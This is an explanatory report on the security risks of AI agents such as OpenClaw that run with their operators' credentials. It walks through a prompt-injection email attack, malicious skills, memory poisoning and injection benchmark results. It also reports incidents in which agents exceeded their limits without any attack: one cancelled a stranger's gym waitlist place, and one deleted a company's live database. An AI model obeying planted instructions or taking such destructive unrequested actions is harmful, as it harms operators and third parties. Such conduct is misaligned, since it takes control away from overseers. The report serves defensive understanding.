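# AI agents with access to the internet and local credentials: security risks and operator negligence

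## What can an agent installed on a computer reach?

An AI agent is software that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, act through other programs. A chatbot gives its text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent passes some of the model's text to programs that open files, run commands, send mail or pay for things. Since late 2025 large numbers of people have installed agents on their own computers, often with access to the files, logins and internet connection already there. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that installs or runs it and grants it access. The harm an agent can do depends largely on what it can access, which is often more than the operator intended.

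*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as the most widely deployed personal agent in early 2026. The developer Peter Steinberger created this free, open-source program, which appeared in November 2025 and was previously called Clawdbot, then Moltbot. A non-profit foundation now looks after the project, and version 2.0 came out in August 2026 (Pogorelec, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, 2026). The operator connects OpenClaw to a separate model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT.

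### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that searches the web, writes a file or executes a command. The paper illustrates the loop with a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

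1. The request arrives as a chat message. A gateway, the part of the agent software that handles communication, checks whether the sender may talk to the agent.
2. The software assembles one long text from its standing instructions, relevant notes (the user's city, say), descriptions of the available tools and the request itself.
3. It sends that text to the model, which returns more text. If the reply has the form of a tool call, such as the name of a weather service and a location, the software parses it and runs the tool.
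4. The software adds the tool's result to the text and sends everything to the model again. The next reply might be a call that writes the figures into a file.
5. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches its limit on steps. The gateway then delivers the final message.

The model produces text, and a process on the operator's machine turns some of that text into actions, such as opening files. The agent can therefore reach whatever that process can reach, and switching to a better model doesn't change this.

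Nobody needs to be present while this happens. A timer or a signal from another service can start the loop, and a run can last up to 48 hours by default, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. Deni Ellis Béchard, who tried the program for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* in early 2026, forwarded it some voice memos to transcribe. It downloaded and installed transcription software from GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and saved the transcripts to his desktop.

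### What OpenClaw connects to and what it stores

OpenClaw's gateway runs continuously on a laptop, a spare computer at home or a server. OpenClaw supports chat apps including WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Slack, iMessage and Microsoft Teams. An operator can also pair a phone, which adds its camera and screen. The agent also connects to the applications it works in. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with live connections to Gmail, the payment processor Stripe and the local disk.

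The software keeps its notes between conversations in a folder called the workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, USER.md the operator's preferences and relationships, and MEMORY.md long-term facts and decisions. Another folder holds skills, which are add-ons of instructions, code or both that give the agent a new ability. The software loads much of this material into the model's input at the start of a session. The agent can also rewrite the files, so an entry it makes in one session can affect what it does days later.

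Pirch and colleagues stress that the instruction files only steer the model's output. A line in AGENTS.md that forbids purchases does not disable the payment tool. Scripts inside a skill, however, run on the machine as ordinary programs.

Settings, login tokens and transcripts sit in a separate hidden folder. The transcripts can contain passwords pasted into a chat, file contents and command output. OpenClaw's *Secrets and storage* warns that any process with access to the disk can read the transcripts. The August release moved sessions into a database, but the database is still a file on the same disk.

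### Why the agent has its user's powers

Desktop operating systems attach most permissions to user accounts, so a program started by an accountant can generally open whatever the accountant can open. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning power a program has because of the account or environment it runs in, without a grant for the particular task. A word processor has this power too, but its programmers fixed in advance the few things it does with it. An agent with a command shell, the text interface through which a user can run nearly any program on the machine, will execute whatever command the model produces. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) notes that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access permissions as the user and can find and use the user's secrets and logins.

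Commands start in the workspace folder but aren't confined to it. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a command with a full file path can reach the rest of the machine unless the operator has switched on a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and networks a process can reach. The sandbox is off by default, as is the approval step, which requires a person's consent before an agent can proceed. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that commands run on the gateway's own machine without prompts.

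OpenClaw openly defends these defaults. It presents the standard installation as an assistant for one trusted operator, with tighter settings available, and its *Security trust model* classes running commands without an approval prompt as an intentional convenience. This describes the trade-off fairly to operators who read it, but those who click through the installation accept the same trade-off without having read about it. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) is more cautious and advises organisations to treat the program as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials".

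Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, writes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T its tools, E the environment in which the tools run and P the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when the agent has more authority than the task requires and exercises it through tool calls. The notation is informal, but it separates tools from authority, which operators easily confuse. Removing a tool shrinks T but doesn't change P. For example, an agent without an email tool can still send email from the command line if it has a shell and the account can send mail.

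### From a shell command to a cloud account

Suppose an operator asks the agent why last night's backup failed. The model produces a command that prints the backup script, which copies files to Amazon's cloud storage. The next command runs Amazon's command-line program to list the files that arrived. That program needs an access key, and by default it looks in a file in the user's home folder, where the operator saved a key months ago for personal use. The program signs the request with that key, and Amazon's servers answer because the signature is valid.

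The agent is now working in a cloud account that nobody gave it. If the key also covers the customer database and permits deletion, the agent could delete the database with one more command, without any attacker or software malfunction. The agent's access can extend further. Goel points to the automated pipelines that companies use to test and release software, which often hold their own production credentials. An agent that can trigger such a pipeline can indirectly use everything the pipeline can access.

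Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.1, which newer models have since surpassed. In the scenario that left secrets in the agent's environment, the agent went beyond its task in all ten unprotected runs. In another, it overstepped in four of ten runs by using the shell when simple file tools would have been enough. Goel designed the scenarios to expose these weaknesses, so the figures show how readily the agent oversteps under those conditions and can't be used to estimate how often it would in ordinary use.

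### Credentials handed over and credentials found

A credential is anything that proves identity or permission to a computer system, such as a password, key, token or logged-in browser session. Operators give agents some credentials deliberately. OpenClaw needs a key for a commercial model and logins for the services it will use, and Vyskočil and colleagues mention that people give general-purpose agents email passwords and credit card numbers. A friend of Béchard's planned to give his agent a preloaded card with a $100 limit, so he would have known exactly how much money he was risking.

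The agent can also find credentials that nobody gave it. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* gives the example of an agent on a developer's laptop that can read SSH keys, which are used to connect to other computers. The operator may have forgotten that the keys exist, and the keys may belong to someone else, such as the operator's employer.

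Browsers fall between the two. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that if a browser profile is already logged in to accounts, the model can access those accounts and their data. By default, OpenClaw gives the agent a separate profile. Another setting attaches the agent to the operator's everyday Chrome, and OpenClaw recommends it when the existing logins matter and the user is at the computer to approve the connection. If the operator stays signed in to everything, that setting can give the agent access to a bank, several shops and a work mailbox.

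An agent's reach also depends on what its credentials permit. A single login usually lets it read a mailbox, send from it and empty it, though some services issue keys that allow only reading. Wang and colleagues' twelve test scenarios cover leaks of private information and risky operations that are hard to reverse, such as refunds and deletions. Reading is often less harmful than writing, but nobody can take back a leaked medical letter, and a file the agent reads may contain the password that lets it write. Deleting a folder does little harm if a backup exists out of the agent's reach. The machine may keep applying changes to schedules and settings in later runs, after the task that prompted them has ended.

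### What the internet adds

An agent with no network connection could still wreck its computer's disk, but most of the damage would stay on that computer. A connection exposes the agent to text that strangers wrote, including web pages, emails, shared documents and skills from a public registry. The agent's loop places that text alongside the operator's request. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar programs and found that all four put trusted and untrusted material into the same model context. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction.

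The agent can also use its internet connection to send out anything it has read, in an email, an upload or a web request. In normal use, an agent that relies on a remote model sends that model's provider the contents of each file it reads into the conversation. The agent can use the same connection to send messages in the operator's name, place orders, make payments or change systems that other people depend on.

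People who can message the agent matter as much as websites do. OpenClaw's maintainers write in the project's trust model that everyone who can message the agent shares its authority over its tools, and that most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". A colleague in the same group chat can ask the agent for a file that her own login would not open. On a shared installation with default settings, an agent outside a sandbox can also read the transcripts of other users' sessions.

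### The parties and their losses

An installed agent has two main kinds of developer, who are distinct from its operator. The model's developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the model and usually runs it on its own servers. The developer of the agent software, which for OpenClaw was Steinberger and is now the foundation, decides which tools exist and which protections are off by default. Skill authors add more code, sometimes anonymously. Legal writers often call the operator the "deployer" or "user", and it is not always clear who that is. If an employee installs an agent on a work laptop without asking, both the employee and the employer could count as the operator.

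A third party is anyone harmed by the agent who is neither its operator nor its developer. If the agent deletes the operator's holiday photographs, the operator bears the loss and can at most seek compensation from the developers. If the deleted folder held a client's accounts, the client is a harmed third party and may seek compensation from the operator. One incident often causes both kinds of harm, because much of the data on anyone's computer concerns other people. An inbox consists mostly of messages that others wrote, so a leak exposes them as well as its owner.

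In the United States, England and Australia, a third party who has no contract with the operator would often sue in negligence. The claimant has to prove four elements: the operator owed them a legal duty to take care (duty), the operator fell below the conduct expected of a reasonable person in the same position (breach), that failure caused the harm (causation), and the harm is of a kind the law compensates (damage).

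## How can an outsider turn an installed agent against its operator?

An outsider can get an operator's files without the operator's password by getting the operator's agent to fetch them. The outsider can plant text in something the agent reads, publish a skill that contains harmful code, or find an agent whose control panel is open to the internet. They can also use ordinary malware to steal the agent's stored credentials without involving the model. Planting text, known as prompt injection, is the only one of these methods specific to language models, and nobody has found a reliable way to stop a model from following planted instructions.

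### One email, step by step

A typical case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document in which the company publishes its safety tests of the model. On an installed agent it would run like this:

1. The attacker sends the operator an email that looks ordinary. Hidden in it is an instruction addressed to an AI agent, telling it to forward the last month's internal messages to an outside address.
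2. The operator, who hasn't opened the email, asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail.
3. The agent software fetches the new messages and adds their full text to the model's input, next to the operator's request.
4. If the attack works, the model produces a tool call that searches the mailbox for internal messages, then another that sends them to the attacker.
5. The software runs both calls. The mail provider accepts them because the agent is logged in as the operator. The agent then delivers the summary, and the operator may notice nothing.

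The attacker didn't need to guess a password or exploit a flaw in the mail program. They didn't need to know the operator either, since they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes. Whether the attacker's crime relieves the operator of liability to the people who wrote the forwarded messages is a separate legal question.

### Why a model can't reliably tell data from commands

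Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a visitor types database code into a web form, and a carelessly written site pastes it into its own query. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as code.

Language models have no equivalent separation. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the software joins everything into one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and that the model may follow an instruction from anywhere in that sequence. Developers label which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and train models to distrust instructions in tool results. This makes the model less likely to obey planted text, but nothing in the software prevents it from obeying.

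The tasks people give agents can also make attacks hard to distinguish from legitimate requests. An operator who tells an agent to deal with the requests in an inbox wants it to act on what other people wrote. A supplier's request for a copy of an invoice looks much like an attacker's request for a copy of a contract, and the agent can't tell from an email's wording whether the sender has the right to ask. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

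The agent is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. In the email example, the mail provider checks that the request comes from the operator's account, which it does, but neither the provider nor the agent software checks whether the operator wanted it. A stronger password wouldn't help, because the agent has already logged in. The agent's ambient authority adds to the damage, because it lets the agent send mail when summarising only requires reading it.

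The agent's own user is usually the one who loses data to a prompt injection. People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its developer's rules, for example by getting it to explain how to make a weapon. Willison warns that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as only a risk to the model company's reputation.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent that can read and send its operator's email has all three through a single tool.

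The theft in the email example requires all three capabilities. If the agent has no access to private data, the attacker can steer it but has nothing to steal. If it reads only what the operator wrote, the attacker's instruction never reaches it. If it can't send anything out, the private data stays on the machine.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such leaks, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the channel through which the data left. Operators who combine tools from different sources have no vendor to do this for them, and the channel is easy to overlook. For example, when an agent loads an image from a web address, or the operator clicks a link, the address can carry stolen text to the server's owner.

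Removing one capability blocks this route to data theft but leaves other attacks open. If an agent cannot send data out, planted text could still lead it to delete files or put a false figure in a summary. An agent with no access to private data could still spend money or send abusive messages. An agent that reads nothing from strangers still runs the code in its skills, and malware on the same computer can read its keys.

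### Malicious skills

OpenClaw users download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026 the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills there and judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%. The researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent for the audit and validated every finding himself. By 16 February Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%.

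Of the first 341 malicious skills, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign. The attackers gave each skill a professional-looking page with instructions to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys and documents. On Windows, the program recorded keystrokes. The attackers disguised the skills as YouTube summarisers, wallet trackers and automatic updaters, and used misspellings of ClawHub's name for some of them.

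The other six worked differently. Two contained what looked like working code for searching a prediction market, with one harmful line buried in it. When the user ran a search, that line gave the attacker live control of the computer. A reviewer who checked only the installation instructions would have missed it.

The Hacker News (2026) and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, both repeated Koi's figure of 341, so the three reports rest on a single count. Unit 42 also cites another security company, Bitdefender, whose figure of about 17% covers the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. Koi's 12% covers the whole marketplace at the time of its audit.

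Neither percentage is the chance that an operator has installed something harmful, because hundreds of near-copies from one campaign inflate the count even if hardly anyone downloaded them. Koi sells protection against malicious add-ons and so benefits if the problem looks large, but it published the names of the 341 skills, which lets others check its work.

ClawHub responded by scanning skills automatically, using the malware-checking service VirusTotal and its own ClawScan. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. The publisher of one had added 22 megabytes of filler to a file, which put it over many scanners' size limits. Another security company, JFrog, had exposed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

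Two of the five skills contained no conventional malware. One, which posed as a financial adviser, fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server each time it ran and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so an operator who inspected the skill before installing it could not have known what it would later recommend. The other skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its publisher's wallet, and the publisher then bought a new token cheaply before allocating any to the agents. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

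### Exposed control panels and stored keys

An operator manages an agent like OpenClaw through a control panel, which normally only the operator's own machine needs to reach. An operator who runs the agent on a rented server, or wants to use it while travelling, may open the panel to the internet. If the panel has no password, or a weak one, a stranger who finds its address can read past conversations and give the agent orders. The agent treats these orders as its operator's, so the stranger doesn't need to hide them in an email.

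It's unclear how many installations are at risk. *Your Agent, Their Asset*, by Wang and colleagues, reports over 220,000 deployed OpenClaw instances and cites the website HackMag, but the HackMag headline refers to instances exposed to the internet. The total number of installations could be much larger, since an agent behind a home router is usually invisible from outside. A stranger might be able to take over far fewer than 220,000, because an exposed panel may still require a password.

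Attackers can also steal the credentials directly. One skill in Koi's audit posed as a weather tool, read the settings file where the agent software keeps its keys, and sent the contents to an outside address. This took only a few lines of code because the file was plain text. Any malware running under the operator's account can do the same, however it got there.

Malware has long stolen passwords, but an agent makes the theft more rewarding because one folder may hold keys for a mailbox, a chat account and a payment service. The thief can use those keys from another computer, even after the operator switches the agent off. The operator has to revoke each key with the service that issued it, which is difficult if they have forgotten which keys the agent had.

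### Poisoned memory

If an attacker gets a false entry into the notes that OpenClaw carries from one session to the next, the agent may act on it in later sessions, long after the original email or web page is gone. This is called memory poisoning. It also weakens the precaution of reading untrusted pages in one session and handling private data in another, because the attacker's text can pass from the first to the second if they share a memory.

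Wang and colleagues tested such attacks in April 2026 on a working copy of OpenClaw connected to Gmail and Stripe. They planted material in three parts of the agent's files: its memory, the identity files that describe its persona and its owner, and its skills. They then sent a request that sounded routine but would cause harm if the agent relied on that material. The two steps usually took place in separate sessions.

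The researchers tested each model on 88 cases, 76 with planted material and 12 without, and averaged the results over five runs. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. They checked whether the action had happened using evidence from outside the agent, such as whether the email had arrived or Stripe had recorded the refund.

| Where the team planted material | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
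|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |

In one memory attack, a false entry said that the owner regularly issued refunds in batches. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without checking. Without the entry, it treated a batch of refunds as a serious step and asked first. In an identity attack, the researchers listed an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location. The agent still identified the login details as sensitive, but it uploaded them because the owner appeared to have chosen the destination.

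The results for skills depended heavily on where the researchers put the harmful part. When it was in a skill's description, which the model reads, Opus 4.6 carried it out in 3.3% of cases. When it was in a script, the rate was 100%, because the model ran the script without reading it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the script first and refused, so its rate was 77.1%. A more careful model therefore helps mainly against harmful content it reads.

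These percentages describe what happens after an attacker has got a message to the agent or persuaded the operator to install a skill. The researchers did both themselves, so the experiment can't show how often real attackers get that far. The models usually accepted what they were told to remember without objection. When the researchers instructed the agent to wait for approval before changing its memory and identity files, it rejected most of the planted entries, but also most of the legitimate ones.

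### Instructions hidden in tool results

*From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) describes another OpenClaw experiment, by a different team. Its test suite, the Personalized Agent Security Bench (PASB), includes an attack closer to the email example. The team collected 131 skills from OpenClaw's public registry that could do damage if misused, such as those that send messages, transfer money or export data. The agent began with an unrelated task, and the result of its first tool call contained a planted instruction to use one of these skills. The attack counted as successful if the agent used that skill in its next step.

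The team tried five styles of planted instruction on Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. With no defence, the attack success rate ranged from 34.2% for the simplest style on Qwen2.5-7B to 66.8% for a combination of styles on Llama-3.1-70B. The stronger of two defences, which surrounded the prompt with protective text, cut the range to 10.5%–22.0%. The agents used some tool in at least 93.8% of trials in every condition, so an operator who saw only that the agent was busy would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

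In a separate test of 40 cases, the attacker messaged the agent directly and tried to change a marked entry in its long-term memory. Without a defence, this worked in 60.4% to 71.5% of cases, depending on the model.

All three models date from 2024, and most operators now connect their agents to much stronger ones, so the figures are a poor guide to those agents. The figures may be more accurate for someone who runs a small free model at home to save money or keep data private, since Qwen2.5-7B can run on a good personal computer.

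### How often injection works against newer models

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of them in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. Gray Swan then built a benchmark from the attacks that worked on many models. The version in Anthropic's September card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5.1, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

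These attacks are a fixed set, but a real attacker can adapt, so Anthropic also reports tests with attacks developed against its own models. The extra protection in the table is a filter that inspects tool results for planted instructions. In the browser test, the protection also includes a check that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | With extra protection |
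|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

Between almost none and more than half of the attempts against the same model thus succeed, depending on the attacker and the task. The 56.87% comes from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 scenarios it was later tested on, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this easier for the attacker than real conditions, which seems right, since outsiders can rarely practise on a copy of their target's set-up. The 0% in the browser comes from Anthropic's own product with all its protections on, so an operator who connects the same model to OpenClaw can't assume the same result.

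Fable 5.1 passes some requests that touch on hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger coding attacker's successes came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An operator who pays for Fable 5.1 may therefore still be exposed to the weaknesses of Opus 4.8.

OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of attacks succeeded against the Sol version when they came in the user's own messages. When the instruction was hidden in material the agent processed, the rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The rates for hidden instructions matter more for an installed agent. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so their figures can't be used to rank their models.

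Even scores on a single benchmark change with its contents. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% at 15 attempts in its card, as The Decoder reported, and 4.8% in Anthropic's September card, which used a version of the benchmark with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios. Both companies have released newer models since these tests, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

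### Why a low rate can still matter

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker a chance of about 10%, and a thousand give about 63%. At the 3.77% that OpenAI measured for Sol, twenty attempts give about 54%. Sending another email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can keep trying. This cumulative risk is why Willison dismisses products that promise to catch 95% of attacks.

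The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice a failed attempt often helps predict the outcome of the next. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, whereas Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. VentureBeat reports a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a screen without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula predicts 86% after ten attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% even after two hundred. This is probably because nearly all attacks fail in some scenarios, while in others they succeed quickly. The formula can also underestimate the success rate if an attacker learns from each failure.

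An attacker who doesn't care which operator falls victim has an easier task. If they send one email to 100,000 agents and each agent has a 0.1% chance of following the planted instruction, they can expect about 100 successes. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but the successes may cluster because many operators run the same software with the same few models. An email that works on one agent may well work on many others, while a different email may work on none.

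## What damage do agents do when nobody is attacking them?

An agent can delete a company's database or cancel a stranger's booking while carrying out an ordinary request from its operator. In 2026 several operators described such accidents, in which nobody had planted an instruction or stolen a key. The agents used access they already had or found to do things their operators hadn't asked for. The two most detailed accounts date from April 2026 and involve Claude Opus 4.6.

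### A cancelled place on a gym waitlist

Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian technology company Affinda, ran OpenClaw with Opus 4.6 and had already let it manage his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. In April he gave it the job of getting him into popular classes at his Melbourne gym. The story became widely known only on 10 August, when ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, reported it. The conversation went roughly like this, according to extracts from the ABC report in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) and the summary in Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*:

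1. Bird asked the agent to book him into a class. Minutes later it reported that it could book several weeks ahead, far beyond the gym's limit.
2. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had tested a cancellation on the person in first place and that "it actually went through". Bird was now third.
3. Bird told the agent to undo this. It answered: "Bad news — I can't add them back."
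4. Bird had the agent draft an email telling the software's provider about the flaw, and he approved the email before it went out.

Gym members normally book through a website or app, which passes their requests to the provider's server through an API, an interface that lets programs communicate. The agent sent requests directly to the API. A server should check both who is making a request and whether they are authorised to make it. As Men's Fitness explains, the gym's software checked authorisation for bookings and waitlist requests, but apparently not for cancellations. A member could therefore cancel another member's place.

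This also probably explains why the agent couldn't repair the damage. It was logged in as Bird, and the server still checked who could join a waitlist, so the agent could remove the other member but not put them back. That person would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue. eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* relays press reports that the agent later conceded it should have used a dry run, a rehearsal that changes nothing.

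### How Bird's own account differs

Bird had written about the incident months earlier in a post on Affinda's website, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. He later deleted it, but an archived copy survives. The post leaves out much of what the ABC reported.

| | Bird's post | ABC report |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the agent could book | Months | "Months" in one place, "several weeks" in another |
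| Request to move up the waitlist | Not mentioned | Bird asked whether it was possible |
| Other members' bookings | The agent could cancel them | The agent cancelled one |
| Attempt to undo the cancellation | Not mentioned | Failed |
| Email to the provider | Bird told the agent to write it | Bird told the agent to write it |

In the post, the agent comes across the flaw while trying to book a class. In the ABC's version, it cancelled someone's place right after Bird asked about moving up the queue. The harm is more surprising in the post's version, because nobody asking for a Pilates booking would expect a stranger to lose a place, whereas moving up a queue usually means getting ahead of someone. Even in the ABC's version, Bird asked only whether the move was possible and didn't ask the agent to remove anyone.

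Both accounts depend on Bird, whose employer sells AI products. This made many readers suspicious, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Bird declined a BBC interview and didn't explain why he had deleted the post, according to the BBC's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, republished by SigmaLive. The ABC didn't name the gym or the software provider, which told the ABC it didn't discuss specific security matters. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, issued advice about the case the next day, but the advice recounted the ABC's report and added no new evidence.

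A later experiment by the security company Aikido makes the story more believable. Its researchers built an imitation gym-booking system with the two reported flaws and connected it to an April version of OpenClaw running Opus 4.6. They never told the agent to exploit a flaw. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the agent got around the booking limit in nine of ten conversations, five times after the first user message. In two conversations, it cancelled another fictional member's reservation.

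The experiment covered one version of OpenClaw and one invented application. Aikido ran the model without extended reasoning, and the researchers thought it would have refused more often with it. The results show that the agent could have done what Bird described, though the cancellation was the less common outcome. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest leading models usually reject such behaviour. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and Anthropic had already found in safety tests that it sometimes took risky actions without asking first.

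### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was Cursor, again running Opus 4.6. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted a long account on X as lifeof_jer, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

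Crane had the agent working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before they go live. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, Railway. The volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway's API. The command, reproduced in the copy of Crane's statement on Readwise, contained little more than a token and the volume's ID. Railway's system ran it without asking for confirmation.

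PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which its services appear. The token also gave access to everything else in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. Crane wrote that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token, and that PocketOS would never have stored it if it had known. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on the case, criticises Railway for issuing such powerful tokens and PocketOS for keeping one in its code.

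Later accounts disagree about how the agent got its access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the deletion partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. Crane's statement describes a token the company had made for another purpose. The accounts are easier to reconcile if giving access includes leaving a usable credential where the agent can read it, as PocketOS did. Crane apparently didn't realise how much the token permitted.

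Several reports also confuse the companies involved. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as Anthropic's product, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* describes it as Railway's. A separate company made Cursor, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway provided the hosting.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had acted to "fix" the mismatch when it should have asked first. News reports called this a confession. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the record of the conversation, so it may be accurate about what happened but unreliable about why.

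### What happened to the backups

Railway offers daily, weekly and monthly backups of a volume and keeps them for six, 27 and 89 days respectively, according to its *Backups* page. It stored these backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Railway's documentation mentioned this, but Crane complained that the warning was buried. The newest backup he could find elsewhere was three months old.

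Rental companies lost access to customer records and bookings, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Crane wrote at first that three months of reservations were gone, but Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. Railway had kept a separate snapshot, a copy of the storage at one moment, that customers couldn't reach. Accounts that end with the deletion therefore overstate the permanent loss.

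Railway also gave customers more time to reverse a deletion. A reply on the company's behalf in a customer's thread on its forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirmed a two-day grace period.

Not every Railway customer who loses data can expect the recovery PocketOS got. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer running a children's science education business asked for the same help. An accidental command had erased data inside the customer's database but left the volume in place. The reply was that the two situations were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

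### Lost lecture notes and 500 messages

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, November 2026). Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story publicly as a warning.

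Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw in January 2026 to send himself a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also messaged random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). The harm was slight, but it affected people who had no part in Boyd's decision to install the agent, and a backup couldn't have undone it.

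### Break-ins during AI companies' own tests

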